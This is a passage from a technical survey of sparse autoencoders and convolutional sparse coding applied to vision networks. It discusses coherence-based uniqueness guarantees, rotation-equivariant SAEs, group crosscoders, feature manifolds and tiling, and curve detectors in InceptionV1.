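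Zeiler and colleagues blamed unstable codes. When a window slides across an edge, the patch code changes abruptly, while the convolutional maps vary smoothly. These abrupt changes make combinations of features harder to learn in a higher layer. Dictionary size may also have contributed. The convolutional first layer had nine filters of 7 by 7 pixels, equivalent to 1,521 patch atoms by the count above, while the patch dictionary had 100. The patch method also needed many more active coefficients to represent an image, because it coded every overlapping patch separately.

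Schultz, Paiton and colleagues (2014), in *Replicating Kernels with a Short Stride Allows Sparse Reconstructions*, measured how many shapes the sharing saves. They trained shapes of 16 by 16 pixels on about 80,000 video frames and varied the stride, the distance between neighbouring copies of a shape. At a stride of 16 the copies do not overlap, so the method amounts to coding separate patches. They adjusted the number of shapes so that the dictionary, counting every copy as an atom, always had twice as many atoms as the image had pixels. This took 512 shapes at stride 16 but only eight at stride 2, and the reconstructions were similar in quality and sparsity. Two shapes at stride 1 did slightly worse.

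The codes are the same length at every stride, so the saving comes from having fewer shapes to learn and fewer for a person to interpret. But Schultz and colleagues measured only reconstruction error and sparsity, so their result does not establish that the eight shapes are the right ones.

There is less evidence that the new features are more useful. In *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (2016, written in 2011), Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues trained the first layer of an image classifier in both ways, then fine-tuned the whole network with labels. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, accuracy was 74.4 per cent after patch training and 77.6 per cent after convolutional training. They saw no such gain on Caltech-101, which has larger images. Their explanation is that redundant filters do more harm when the network's internal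 maps are small.

### When a convolutional code is the right one

Readable atoms are of little use if two different sparse codes can rebuild the same signal, because nobody can then tell from the signal alone which features are present.

The standard guarantee, for any dictionary of unit-length atoms, depends on the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. A code that rebuilds the signal exactly is the unique sparsest one if its number of nonzero coefficients is less than

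$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

Two practical pursuit algorithms are then guaranteed to find it. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) adds atoms one at a time, choosing the one that best matches the remaining part of the signal, and refits the coefficients after each addition. Basis pursuit (BP) selects the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that reconstruct the signal.

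To prove uniqueness, suppose two different codes rebuild the same signal. Their difference is then a combination of atoms that sums to zero. Let $k$ be the number of atoms in this combination, and let $c$ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. Each of the other atoms can cancel at most $\mu|c|$ of the contribution from the atom with coefficient $c$, so there must be at least $1/\mu$ other atoms, and $k$ must be at least $1 + 1/\mu$. If each code has fewer than $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$ nonzeros, their difference has too few nonzeros to meet this bound, so the two codes must be the same.

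This guarantee is nearly worthless when applied to a whole convolutional dictionary. The coherence now includes the overlaps between atoms and their shifted copies, and it obeys a lower bound:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{m(2n-1)-1}}$$

The lower bound on coherence is zero for one shape, because a shape and all its shifts can be perpendicular to one another, and it approaches $1/\sqrt{2n}$ as the number of shapes grows. In an earlier version of the paper, Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2016) give the example of atoms of length $n = 128$, for which the coherence is at least about 1/16. The guarantee then covers at most eight active atoms in the entire signal, however long the signal is.

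Papyan and colleagues solved this problem by counting locally. They define a stripe as the list of coefficients of all the atoms that overlap a given window, which makes $(2n-1)m$ coefficients. If $\gamma_i$ is the stripe for window $i$ and $\|\gamma_i\|_0$ is its number of nonzeros, their measure of sparsity is the count in the fullest stripe:

$$\|z\|_{0,\infty} = \max_i \|\gamma_i\|_0$$

A hundred active atoms give a high value if they are crowded into one stretch of signal and a low value if they are spread along a long signal.

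Their main theorem has the same form as the classical guarantee. If

$$\|z\|_{0,\infty} < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

then $z$ is the unique sparsest code by this measure, and both OMP and BP recover it. The cancellation argument shows why a local count is enough. Atoms that do not overlap have an inner product of zero, so only atoms in the stripe around the one with the largest coefficient can help to cancel it. The limit now applies to each stripe separately, and the total number of active atoms can grow in proportion to the length of the signal. A sharper version of the theorem takes account of how overlap varies with distance, which helps when active atoms are far apart.

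To test the theorem, Papyan and colleagues designed a dictionary of two shapes of length 64 for signals of length 640. Its coherence was unusually low, at 0.09, compared with a lower bound of 0.063. Since ½(1 + 1/0.09) is 6.06, the theorem guarantees recovery when at most six of the 254 coefficients in each stripe are nonzero. They generated random codes with 1 to 300 nonzeros, 500 codes for each number, and tried to recover them from the resulting signals. They describe the guarantee as "far from being tight".

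A second experiment used the same dictionary with a little noise. BP found the right atoms until there were about 20 per stripe, and OMP until there were about 40. The stricter theorem for BP with noise guarantees recovery only up to about four. A guarantee has to cover the hardest arrangement of atoms, and random arrangements are much easier. Six is therefore a safe minimum for this dictionary but a poor predictor of where recovery fails.

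### Smooth atoms and their near copies

Learned atoms are seldom this distinct from their own shifts. Moving a smooth atom by one position barely changes it, so an overlap of 0.9 with the nearest copy is typical. The limit is then ½(1 + 1/0.9) = 1.06, so the theorem applies only when each stripe has at most one active atom. For it to apply with two active atoms per stripe, the coherence would have to be below one third.

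Simon and Elad (2019) argue in *Rethinking the CSC Model for Natural Images* that this makes the basic convolutional model unsuitable for photographs. Photographs are mostly smooth, so a sparse code needs smooth atoms, but the theorem needs atoms that differ from their own shifts. Their extreme case is a constant atom. If its length is 8, it overlaps its nearest shifted copy by 7/8, and the theorem allows only one active atom in any 15 neighbouring positions. Each atom covers eight positions, leaving gaps of at least seven positions that the code cannot represent.

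They then tried to remove noise from photographs with a fixed dictionary of 11 by 11 pixel cosine patterns. At the lightest noise level, the full convolutional dictionary reached an image quality of 28.99 decibels (higher is better), while coding patches separately and averaging them reached 31.23. Next they allowed atoms only at every tenth position in each direction, repeated the pursuit for every offset of this coarser grid, and averaged the results, which gave 31.46 decibels. At the heaviest noise level, the three methods reached 18.83, 23.28 and 23.66 decibels, in the same order.

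Simon and Elad attribute the poor result at stride 1 to high coherence, which lets the code fit the noise. But the two conditions also differ in averaging, since the result at stride 10 is an average of 100 reconstructions and the result at stride 1 is a single one. Simon and Elad show that averaging approximates the estimate with the least expected error, which mixes many possible codes and is not sparse. Averaging can therefore improve the image while giving a less definite list of features.

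A short stride also reduced performance much less when they trained a network to learn its filters for the task. At a medium noise level, the trained network reached 28.74 decibels at stride 1 and 29.11 at the best stride. The fixed dictionary reached 25.78 and 28.88, but on different test images.

Successful convolutional dictionaries for photographs have mostly avoided smooth content. Schultz and colleagues filtered their video frames before training, and Zeiler and colleagues trained on filtered images. To rebuild unfiltered images, Zeiler and colleagues added a separate map for slow variation, with a smoothness penalty instead of a sparsity penalty. A dictionary for activations might need similar treatment, because an SAE's offset $b_d$ subtracts the same vector at every square and so cannot remove a component that changes slowly across the image.

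### The sparse autoencoder as the case n = 1

Activations have channels as well as positions. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016) extend the theory to this case in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* by treating each layer's activation as a signal with its own convolutional dictionary. (They also interpret the network's forward pass as a simple pursuit.) Each atom covers $n$ positions and all the channels at those positions, and shifts by whole positions. A stripe still holds $(2n-1)m$ coefficients, or $(2n-1)^2m$ on a two-dimensional grid where each atom covers $n \times n$ positions.

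When an SAE runs on the vector at each grid square, its atoms cover one square, so $n = 1$ and $2n-1 = 1$. Atoms at different squares share no coordinates, so their inner products are zero. Each stripe is just the code at a single square, and $\|z\|_{0,\infty}$ is the largest number of atoms active at any one square. The theorem's condition reduces to the classical one for a single vector and a single dictionary.

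Patch and convolutional dictionaries are also the same when $n = 1$, so an SAE that all squares share is already a convolutional dictionary with filters one square wide. A dictionary of image patches fills up with shifted copies because an atom can overlap a patch in several ways. That cause is absent here, since an atom one square wide can overlap a one-square window in only one way.

The classical condition is still very demanding. The main dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions. The Welch bound implies that any dictionary of that size has a coherence of at least 0.041, so the guarantee covers at most 12 active atoms, even for the best possible dictionary. A single pair of atoms with an overlap of 0.5 would reduce that limit to one. The guarantee also applies to OMP and BP, which are more powerful than an SAE's one-step encoder. If an SAE finds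 the right code, something other than this guarantee must explain it, perhaps the gap between worst-case and typical arrangements that appeared in the simulations.

An SAE of this kind does not account for the overlap between the inputs of neighbouring squares. In a convolutional layer with 3 by 3 windows, the windows for two adjacent squares share six of their nine squares, and the parts of the image that affect the two squares overlap more with each layer.

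If a feature occupies a block of 3 by 3 squares, the SAE receives nine different slices of it, one from each square. If the slices all have the same channel pattern at different strengths, one atom fits them all, and its map contains a small patch of activity wherever the feature occurs. But if the channel pattern changes across the block, for example because the feature is a curve whose parts excite different orientation channels, the SAE may need nine atoms for that one feature, or 25 for a block of 5 by 5. Each atom might be interpretable by itself, perhaps as the left end of an arc, and the reconstruction might be excellent, but no atom would represent the whole curve.

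### What a wider kernel would gain and cost

An SAE with atoms three squares wide could describe the curve with one atom and one active coefficient. Neighbouring coefficients would contribute to the same reconstruction, so the sparsity penalty would discourage describing one object several times.

Researchers might not have to know the right width in advance. Schultz and colleagues trained 32 shapes with patches of 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixels on a side. The shapes stayed about the same size, leaving most of the larger patches nearly empty, and reconstruction quality hardly changed. The experiment used images, and activations could behave differently.

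But wider atoms bring back the problem of near copies. An atom with the same channel pattern at all nine of its squares has an overlap of 6/9 with a copy of itself shifted by one square, which is enough to reduce the guarantee to one active atom per stripe. A stripe would now cover 25 squares and, with 4,096 atoms, hold 102,400 coefficients. These uniform atoms are the most affected, and a one-square SAE could already represent them. In a layer with 512 channels, each atom would also have 4,608 numbers to learn instead of 512.

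Training can also settle on a trivial solution. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* reports that a convolutional autoencoder without regularisation learns delta functions, which are filters with a single nonzero weight. These filters copy the input into the maps and back out. The paper shows the same outcome for an autoencoder trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, on photographs of house numbers. A sparsity penalty discourages copying, but if the penalty is too weak, a wide SAE might still learn atoms that use only one of their nine squares. These would be ordinary SAE atoms that take more compute to train.

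A longer stride reduces the coherence by excluding the nearest copies. Papyan, Romano and Elad built an example with a coherence of 0.00024 from a wavelet of length 29 at stride 6. But that dictionary has one atom for every six dimensions of the signal, so it cannot rebuild most signals. A stride also interferes with weight tying, because a feature that falls between two permitted positions has to be represented another way, and a dictionary with enough shapes may learn shifted copies of a shape to cover those positions.

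### What the theorems assume

Both versions of the theory assume the dictionary is known and establish when a pursuit algorithm finds the right code. An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, and the theory doesn't establish when training finds the right atoms. A wrong dictionary with low coherence would meet the theory's condition just as well as the right one.

The theorems also assume that the signal is a sparse sum of atoms plus limited noise. For activations, this is premise 1, and low coherence in a trained dictionary is not evidence for it. The proofs treat the signal as wrapping around at its ends, so no position is at an edge. Many convolutional networks instead pad the grid with zeros, which can give the same feature different activations near the border.

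When a convolutional dictionary is learned, the data also determine each atom only up to a shift. If an atom moves two positions to the right within its window and its map moves two positions to the left, their convolution does not change. *Structured Local Optima in Sparse Blind Deconvolution* (2018) studies how to recover one unknown shape from a signal that contains many copies of it. It scores an estimate by its best match among all shifts of the true shape, each cut off where it leaves the window. The estimates improved as the signal became longer and the copies rarer.

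This means researchers have to try every shift when they check whether two training runs found the same atom. It also means a map gives a feature's location only up to a constant offset, so a heat map drawn from it may be a square or two away from the object it marks. A one-square SAE avoids this problem because its atoms have no room to shift.

### How far weight tying justifies pooling

Premise 2 claims that all positions can share one dictionary and that researchers can treat the vectors at different positions as separate samples. Weight tying is a good argument for the shared dictionary. Away from the borders, an input pattern produces the same channel vector at every square, as long as it shifts by a whole number of steps on the layer's grid. A separate dictionary for each square would have to relearn the same atoms from a fraction of the data. Some features are more common in some places,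 such as sky near the top of photographs, but this changes only how often an atom is active at each square, not what it means.

A transformer also applies the same weights to every token, so in this respect pooling is about as well justified for grid squares as for text.

Weight tying does not justify coding each square separately. A network with tied weights can represent a feature by one channel pattern or by different patterns arranged across several squares. Separate coding does little harm in the first case but splits the feature in the second. To see which is more common, researchers could train a dictionary on a layer with atoms that span 3 by 3 squares, then check whether the channel pattern varies from square to square within each atom. If the pattern seldom varies, a one-square SAE loses little.

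## Translation and rotation: features that move with the input

A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so it responds to a curve in the same way wherever the curve appears in the image. An SAE on a convolutional layer can therefore use one atom for a feature across all positions. Weight sharing doesn't extend to rotation, so the SAE usually needs several atoms to cover the same feature at different orientations.

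### Equivariance, invariance and orbits

Suppose five numbers are arranged in a ring, $x = (3, 1, 0, 0, 0)$, and $g$ moves each number one place to the right, so that $gx = (0, 3, 1, 0, 0)$. Five shifts return the signal to $x$. The five different signals along the way form the orbit of $x$, the set of all signals that repeated shifts can turn it into.

A function $f$ is invariant if transforming its input leaves its output alone, and equivariant if its output changes in step with the input:

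$$f(gx) = f(x) \;\;\text{(invariant)}, \qquad f(gx) = g f(x) \;\;\text{(equivariant)}$$

Taking the maximum is invariant because the largest number is 3 for every signal in the orbit. Subtracting each number's left neighbour from it is equivariant. It turns $x$ into $(3, -2, -1, 0, 0)$ and $gx$ into $(0, 3, -2, -1, 0)$, which is the same result shifted one place to the right. Unlike the maximum, the differences preserve the position of the 3.

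### Shifts and rotations in a convolutional layer

Let $A_x(p)$ be the channel vector at grid square $p$ when the input image is $x$. If $g$ shifts the image by $t$ squares, tied weights give

$$A_{gx}(p) = A_x(p - t)$$

When the image shifts, every channel vector reappears unchanged at another square. An SAE applied at each square computes its code from the channel vector alone, so each atom's activation map shifts with the image. This is true for any SAE weights, so it is not evidence that the SAE has found good features.

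Rotating an image moves activity to other squares, as translation does, but it also changes the vectors. Suppose a layer has one channel for horizontal edges and one for vertical edges. A square on a horizontal edge has the vector $(1, 0)$. After a quarter turn of the image, the edge lies on a different square and the vector there is $(0, 1)$. These vectors are perpendicular, so an SAE needs two atoms for what a person might call one feature, and it may need 16 for a curve that can point in 16 directions.

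### Where shift equivariance fails

The equation for shifts is exact only under ideal conditions. Many networks shrink the grid by computing outputs at every second position, a stride of two. Keeping every second number of $(0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0)$, starting with the first, leaves $(0, 1, 1, 0)$. If the input moves two places to the right, the output moves one place and becomes $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. But if the input moves one place, the output is $(0, 0, 2, 0)$, a different pattern. Max pooling, which keeps the larger number in each pair, has a milder form of the same problem. It gives $(0, 2, 1, 0)$ before a one-place shift and $(0, 1, 2, 0)$ after it.

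After three such halvings, a layer is exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of eight pixels, so a feature can sit at 64 different offsets from the grid. A broad, smooth shape will look much the same at all of them, but a fine texture may activate different channels at different offsets, and an SAE could learn several atoms for it.

Zero padding at the image's borders causes a different failure. Each layer with 3 by 3 windows widens the affected margin by one square. After five such layers on a 14 by 14 grid, the padding can influence every square except the central 4 by 4, although its influence may be slight far from the edge.

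Objects wider than one square do not break equivariance, because all their activity moves together. If the SAE splits such an object among several atoms, it splits it the same way at every position.

Vision transformers are the hardest case. The standard design cuts an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector $u$, and adds a vector $p_i$ that depends on the patch's position. Shifting the image by one whole patch changes $u + p_i$ into $u + p_j$. An SAE could handle this by using separate atoms for position and content. But later layers can mix the two, for example by responding differently to blue at the top of the picture, and the same content may then need different atoms in different places. Shifts smaller than a patch also change what each patch contains, as they would in a convolution with a stride of 16. Pooling vectors from all positions is therefore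 harder to justify for a vision transformer than for a convolutional network.

It is unclear how many extra atoms these failures produce in practice. The main experiments on symmetry and SAEs use rotations and reflections, not shifts.

### An SAE with rotation built in

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, extend the linear representation hypothesis to inputs with symmetries. If $\psi(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, with atoms $d_i$ and coefficients $z_i(x)$, they propose that

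$$\psi(gx) = \rho(g)\,\psi(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,\rho(g)\,d_i$$

Here $\rho(g)$ is a matrix that depends on the transformation but not on the image. Transforming the image transforms the atoms and leaves the code unchanged. In the example with two edge channels, $\rho$ for a quarter turn swaps the channels. Shifts fit the same equation. If $\psi(x)$ is a whole convolutional layer, $\rho(g)$ moves numbers from square to square. The network's design fixes the matrix for shifts, but researchers have to estimate the one for rotation.

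Their equivariant SAE has two parts, which they train separately. For the first, they choose one member of each image's orbit as the canonical version, such as the upright one, and train an SAE to give every member the same code. In one variant, the encoder $E$ and decoder $D$ receive the activation of a transformed image and have to rebuild the canonical activation, with the loss

$$\|\psi(x) - D(E(\psi(gx)))\|_2^2$$

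Two other variants rebuild canonical activations from themselves, and add a penalty if the transformed image gives a different code or a different reconstruction. The second part is a matrix $M$ that imitates a quarter turn. Applying it $p$ times should imitate $p$ quarter turns, so they minimise

$$\|\psi(g^p x) - M^p \psi(x)\|_2^2$$

A second matrix handles flips. To rebuild the activation of a turned image, the method decodes the canonical activation and then applies $M^p$.

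Erdogan and Lucic first tested this on artificial data in 16 dimensions, with 8, 16, 18 or 32 true features. Each of $N$ features was active with probability $1/N$, so on average one was active at a time. They compared their equivariant SAEs with ordinary SAEs, with SAEs whose atoms must be weighted averages of real activations, and with versions of both that had four times as many atoms. As the number of features grew, the equivariant SAEs found the true directions better than the others and detected more reliably when a feature was present, but their reconstructions were worse. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the ordinary SAEs learned atoms that match no true feature but help reconstruct many different inputs.

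The artificial data were built to fit the extended hypothesis, which favours a method that assumes it. Even so, the method did not solve the problem. With 32 features and randomly chosen canonical versions, the learned atoms had an average overlap of about 0.8 with the true ones (1 is a perfect match), but the best single atom for each feature detected it with an F1 score of only 0.29 to 0.45. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.

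### Shapes, galaxies and blood cells

Real networks may not satisfy the hypothesis, so it matters how well a single learned matrix predicts the effect of rotating an image. The table shows the share of variance in the rotated image's activation that the matrix explains, alongside the share explained by assuming that rotation leaves the activation unchanged.

| Images | Network | No change | Learned matrix |
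|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Convolutional autoencoder | 18% | 99% |
| Shapes | MLP autoencoder | 67% | 99.8% |
| Shapes | Vision transformer | 95% | 98% |
| Galaxies | Convolutional classifier | 91% | 94% |
| Blood cells | Vision transformer | 78% | 88% |

With flips included, the matrices still explained more than 97 per cent of the variance for all three networks on the shapes. This is only a small gain for the vision transformer, where assuming no change already explained 95 per cent.

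The convolutional autoencoder shows by far the largest gain, but it is an unusual convolutional network. Its last encoding layer has a window that covers the whole remaining grid, so it reduces each image to a single vector of 256 numbers and leaves no squares to compare. The galaxy network is more typical because its SAE received the channel vector at each square. The learned matrix raised explained variance there by only three percentage points.

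Erdogan and Lucic then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a known property from the SAE's output. Each image in the shapes dataset contains four shapes, one per quadrant, chosen from eight kinds. The probes covered 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain shape is present or has a certain orientation. Across different settings and types of question, an equivariant SAE had the best average score in 79 of 80 comparisons with the ordinary and weighted-average SAEs. In one typical setting, with eight active atoms of which the probe could use four, equivariant SAEs had an F1 score of about 0.77 for orientation, against 0.55 for an ordinary SAE, and 0.73 to 0.75 for the presence of a shape, against 0.66.

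The orientation result comes partly from the set-up. The equivariant code is meant to discard orientation, and the method restores it only by applying $M^p$, which requires knowing how far the image has turned. An ordinary SAE has to encode orientation itself. Presence does not depend on orientation, so the smaller gain on that question is the fairer measure.

The galaxy and cell experiments avoid this problem because their probes used the code alone to predict classes that do not depend on orientation. The galaxy dataset had 10,000 images in four classes, and the cell dataset had 41,906 images of 18 types of blood cell. Equivariant SAEs gave the most accurate probes on both. On galaxies, these probes matched probes trained on the network's own activations once they could use enough features. Equivariant SAEs generally had worse reconstructions than ordinary SAEs, as they did for the vision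 transformer on shapes, but on the two small autoencoders their reconstructions were better than those of ordinary SAEs of the same size. The best of the three training variants on blood cells was the worst on galaxies, so it is not yet clear how best to train equivariant SAEs.

Galaxies and blood cells have no natural upright position, so images of them are unusually suitable for testing the hypothesis, which concerns rotating a whole image. Photographs of streets and animals do have an upright position, and their parts can turn independently. A photograph may contain one curve at 30 degrees and another at 80, and a single matrix applied to the whole activation cannot turn one curve without turning the other.

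### Group crosscoders

In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) keeps the transformed versions of a feature side by side instead of predicting them with a shared matrix. A crosscoder is an SAE variant that uses one code to rebuild several activations, for example from several layers. In a group crosscoder, the encoder receives the activation at one point of the original image, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the activations at the corresponding point in every transformed copy.

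Each atom therefore has one block of numbers per transformation. Gorton used 16 rotations, each with and without a reflection, on InceptionV1's mixed3b layer. The layer has 480 channels, so each atom has 32 blocks of 480 numbers. The training points came from inside a circular mask, to avoid effects at the image's edge.

The blocks show a feature's symmetries. If a feature responds to straight lines, its block for a half turn closely resembles its block for no turn, since a line looks the same upside down, whereas a curve detector's blocks match again only after a full turn. Rotating a feature shifts its blocks cyclically, so two atoms belong to the same family if some cyclic shift makes their blocks match.

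Atoms compared in this way formed clusters that largely matched feature families earlier researchers had described by hand, such as curves and corners. An ordinary SAE's atoms formed less distinct clusters. But Gorton compared those atoms directly, without trying all the rotations, so some of the difference may come from the similarity measure rather than the training.

A group crosscoder still learns a separate atom for each of several curve orientations, because photographs contain curves at every angle. It therefore doesn't reduce the number of atoms, but it does show how they are related. Its size also grows with the number of transformations, while the equivariant SAE needs only one matrix for all the rotations. However, the group crosscoder allows each feature to respond to rotation in its own way, and that response need not be linear.

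### How an SAE tiles a circle

Sixteen rotations are a sample from a continuous range. As a curve in the input rotates, the activation that represents it can trace a loop that closes after 360 degrees. Researchers call a curved set of activations like this a feature manifold. An SAE has only straight directions to cover the loop, and it often does so by tiling, which means placing many atoms along the loop, each active for a short stretch.

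The L1 penalty gives one reason for it. Suppose a feature's activations lie on a circle of radius 1 in a plane. Four atoms, pointing up, down, left and right, can rebuild every point exactly. With $n$ evenly spaced atoms, any point can be rebuilt from the two nearest ones, and the average sum of coefficients is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

When a feature traces a circle, the sparsity penalty is 1.27 with four atoms, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24, so it keeps falling even though the extra atoms don't improve the reconstruction. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 atoms on such a circle, and the loss did fall gradually as each atom covered a smaller part of it.

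They worry that common manifolds could use up atoms that rare features need. In a simulation where the most common feature was such a manifold and all the others were simple directions, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only three million features.

But tiling stopped early when the feature also varied in strength. When points lay between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, the SAEs gained almost nothing from having more than about two atoms per dimension, which for a circle means the original four. The one-step encoder is a likely reason. An atom needs a threshold to respond only to a narrow arc, but the width of that arc then depends on the feature's strength. With a threshold of 0.9, an atom responds within 26 degrees of its direction at strength 1, within 63 degrees at strength 2, and not at all at strength 0.5. No threshold gives narrow tiles at every strength. Michaud and colleagues consider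 varying strength the more realistic case and leave open whether large SAEs waste atoms in practice.

In an SAE with 7,680 atoms trained on the convolutional network's mixed3b layer, a substantial fraction of atoms pointed in nearly the same direction as another atom, whereas SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 had very few such pairs. Finely tiled curves would produce this pattern, but so would duplicate atoms, which the L1 penalty does little to prevent.

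### Whether tiling is a failure

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of atoms is active everywhere on the manifold and serves as coordinates, as the up, down, left and right atoms roughly do for a circle. In shattering, each region has its own atoms. In dilution, many atoms cover overlapping regions, and no small group represents the whole manifold.

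Five kinds of SAE trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B showed mostly dilution when examined on concepts such as years, temperatures and days of the week. Adding atoms kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well past the number of dimensions it occupies. For years, some atoms responded to the last digit, so they were active once a decade, while others responded to the decade. The atoms together preserved the geometry, but reading their labels one at a time would not reveal it. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* raises the related objection that the days of the week lie in order on a circle, and a list of seven features leaves out that order.

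Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, change the unit of the dictionary to fix this. Their block-sparse featurizer groups atoms into blocks and rebuilds the activation from a few blocks:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in S} D_j z_j$$

Here $D_j$ holds the atoms of block $j$, $z_j$ is a vector with a few coordinates, and $S$ is the set of active blocks. In two of their three versions, $S$ contains the $k$ blocks with the longest $z_j$. The length of $z_j$ indicates how strongly a feature is present, and its direction indicates which variant of the feature it is. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland's paired atoms for moving edges separated amplitude from phase in much the same way.

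On artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, single blocks explained 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each shape, compared with 53 per cent for an SAE. These data were built with the structure that the blocks are designed to capture, so the result for InceptionV1 is more informative. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) had used an SAE to find curve detectors at orientations that no single neuron covers, with a separate atom for each. Fel and colleagues found one block that stayed active at every orientation.

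This block had 16 dimensions. As an artificial curve turned through a full circle, the block's output was mostly a sum of three loops. The first went round once per full turn of the curve and accounted for 59 per cent of the variance, the second went round twice (18 per cent), and the third went round three times (12 per cent). The second loop returns to its start after a half turn, which may be why some of the network's neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve upside down.

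Blocks may also help with objects wider than one patch. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun show a block in the vision transformer DINOv3 whose coordinates change smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top. The featurizer encodes each patch separately, but the patches share a block, so the arch remains one feature.

InceptionV1's own neurons divide up the range of orientations, and later layers receive the curve only through those neurons. A description in terms of separate orientations therefore matches something the network does, so Fel and colleagues go too far, at least for InceptionV1, when they call the many curve atoms an artifact of the SAE. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which applies blocks to models that control robots, makes a milder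 criticism. Several SAE atoms can together represent a multi-dimensional feature, but the SAE cannot mark them as a group.

The best defence of tiling comes from a study of a language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line of text. The model tracks the number of characters in the line so far, and its average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, almost all of it within six dimensions. Ten dictionary features tile this curve. Only two or three are active at a time, and combining them reproduces all 150 averages well. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to curve detectors and treat the tiles and the curve as two descriptions of one thing. They found the curve through the features, which they could learn without first guessing what the model was counting.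 But ten features and all their interactions are harder to follow than one curve, a drawback they call a "complexity tax".

In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, its summary of its own Llama work, Goodfire also accepts that SAEs are still useful to people who know their limits. Some features may really be separate. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a model that encodes three-dimensional objects. Smooth variation might seem likely in such a model, but they found that the SAE's features behaved more like discrete states.

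Tiles are good enough for reading a network if someone groups them, but they are more of a problem for editing it. Changing a single atom can push the activation off the curve, to a point that the network never produces by itself. Bhalla and colleagues offer this as one reason why steering with single features often works badly. Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's line breaks by moving the activation to another point on the curve, within the six-dimensional space. In a convolutional layer, deleting one of several overlapping curve atoms would leave its neighbours active, and the network might still recognise the curve in the image.

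## What sparse autoencoders have found in convolutional networks

Curve detectors, the units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, were an obvious first test for SAEs on a convolutional network because researchers already knew a great deal about them. Ten of these units are in layer mixed3b. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and less as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Brightness, texture and colour have little effect on the response.

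### Curve detectors as single units

Several experiments support the label. When researchers adjusted an image's pixels to make a unit as active as possible (feature visualisation), they always got curves, even when they also optimised for variety. They also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated a particular unit. The photographs that activated it most contained curves near its preferred orientation. Some artificial curves raised a unit's activity to 24 standard deviations above average. Drawings of sharp angles had less effect, and the response grew as the angles became rounder.

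Weak responses are harder to interpret. The most closely studied unit is active in about 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly. Many of the photographs that activate it weakly contain no obvious curve. Curves and imperfect curves account for about 55 per cent of its total activity. Very small changes to a drawn curve can change its response by several standard deviations.

All of these experiments concern what activates the units. They leave open what the classifier does with the result.

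The family's ten units also leave two wide ranges of orientation and some narrower ones uncovered. Other units in the layer partly fill these gaps, but each responds to curves at two very different orientations. These "double curve" detectors looked like a case of superposition, with one unit taking part in two features.

### Factoring activations into parts

Before SAEs, researchers often looked for groups of units with nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF). If the rows of a table $A$ are the activation vectors of many grid squares, NMF looks for

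$$A \approx Z D^\top, \qquad Z \ge 0, \quad D \ge 0$$

The columns of $D$ are the atoms, and each row of $Z$ is the code for one square. Neither matrix can have negative entries, so atoms can only add to one another. This suits layers that end in a ReLU, whose activations are never negative. NMF divides a single photograph into regions with similar activations. When applied to many butterfly photographs at once, it finds a group of channels that respond to butterflies in general.

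CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability), a 2023 method, uses NMF to explain the decisions of image classifiers. Fel and colleagues place SAEs in the same tradition of dictionary learning as CRAFT and a second 2023 paper, which gives a unifying account of concept extraction. These methods all approximate activations using a set of atoms, but under different constraints. K-means gives each square one active atom with a coefficient of one, PCA requires perpendicular atoms, and NMF forbids negative numbers.

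NMF differs from an SAE in three ways that matter for superposition. First, it usually has far fewer atoms than the layer has channels, so it summarises the layer instead of listing everything stored there. Second, it has no trained encoder, so finding the code for a new square means solving a small optimisation problem. Third, an SAE's atoms can have negative entries, which lets one atom raise some channels and lower others. NMF's atoms can't, so they have less room to spread out. In two dimensions, three atoms can all point at least 60 degrees apart if negative entries are allowed, which limits their overlap to 0.5. Without negative entries, all three must fit within a right angle, so at least one pair overlaps by 0.71 or more.

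### The missing curve detectors

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied SAEs to the network's five early layers, from the first convolution up to mixed3b. Gorton's SAEs used an L1 penalty and had twice as many atoms as channels in the first layer, four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. Those last two layers each consist of parallel branches with different window sizes, whose outputs the network joins. To save computation, Gorton trained only on the 3 by 3 branch in mixed3a and the 5 by 5 branch in mixed3b, where most of the known curve detectors are.

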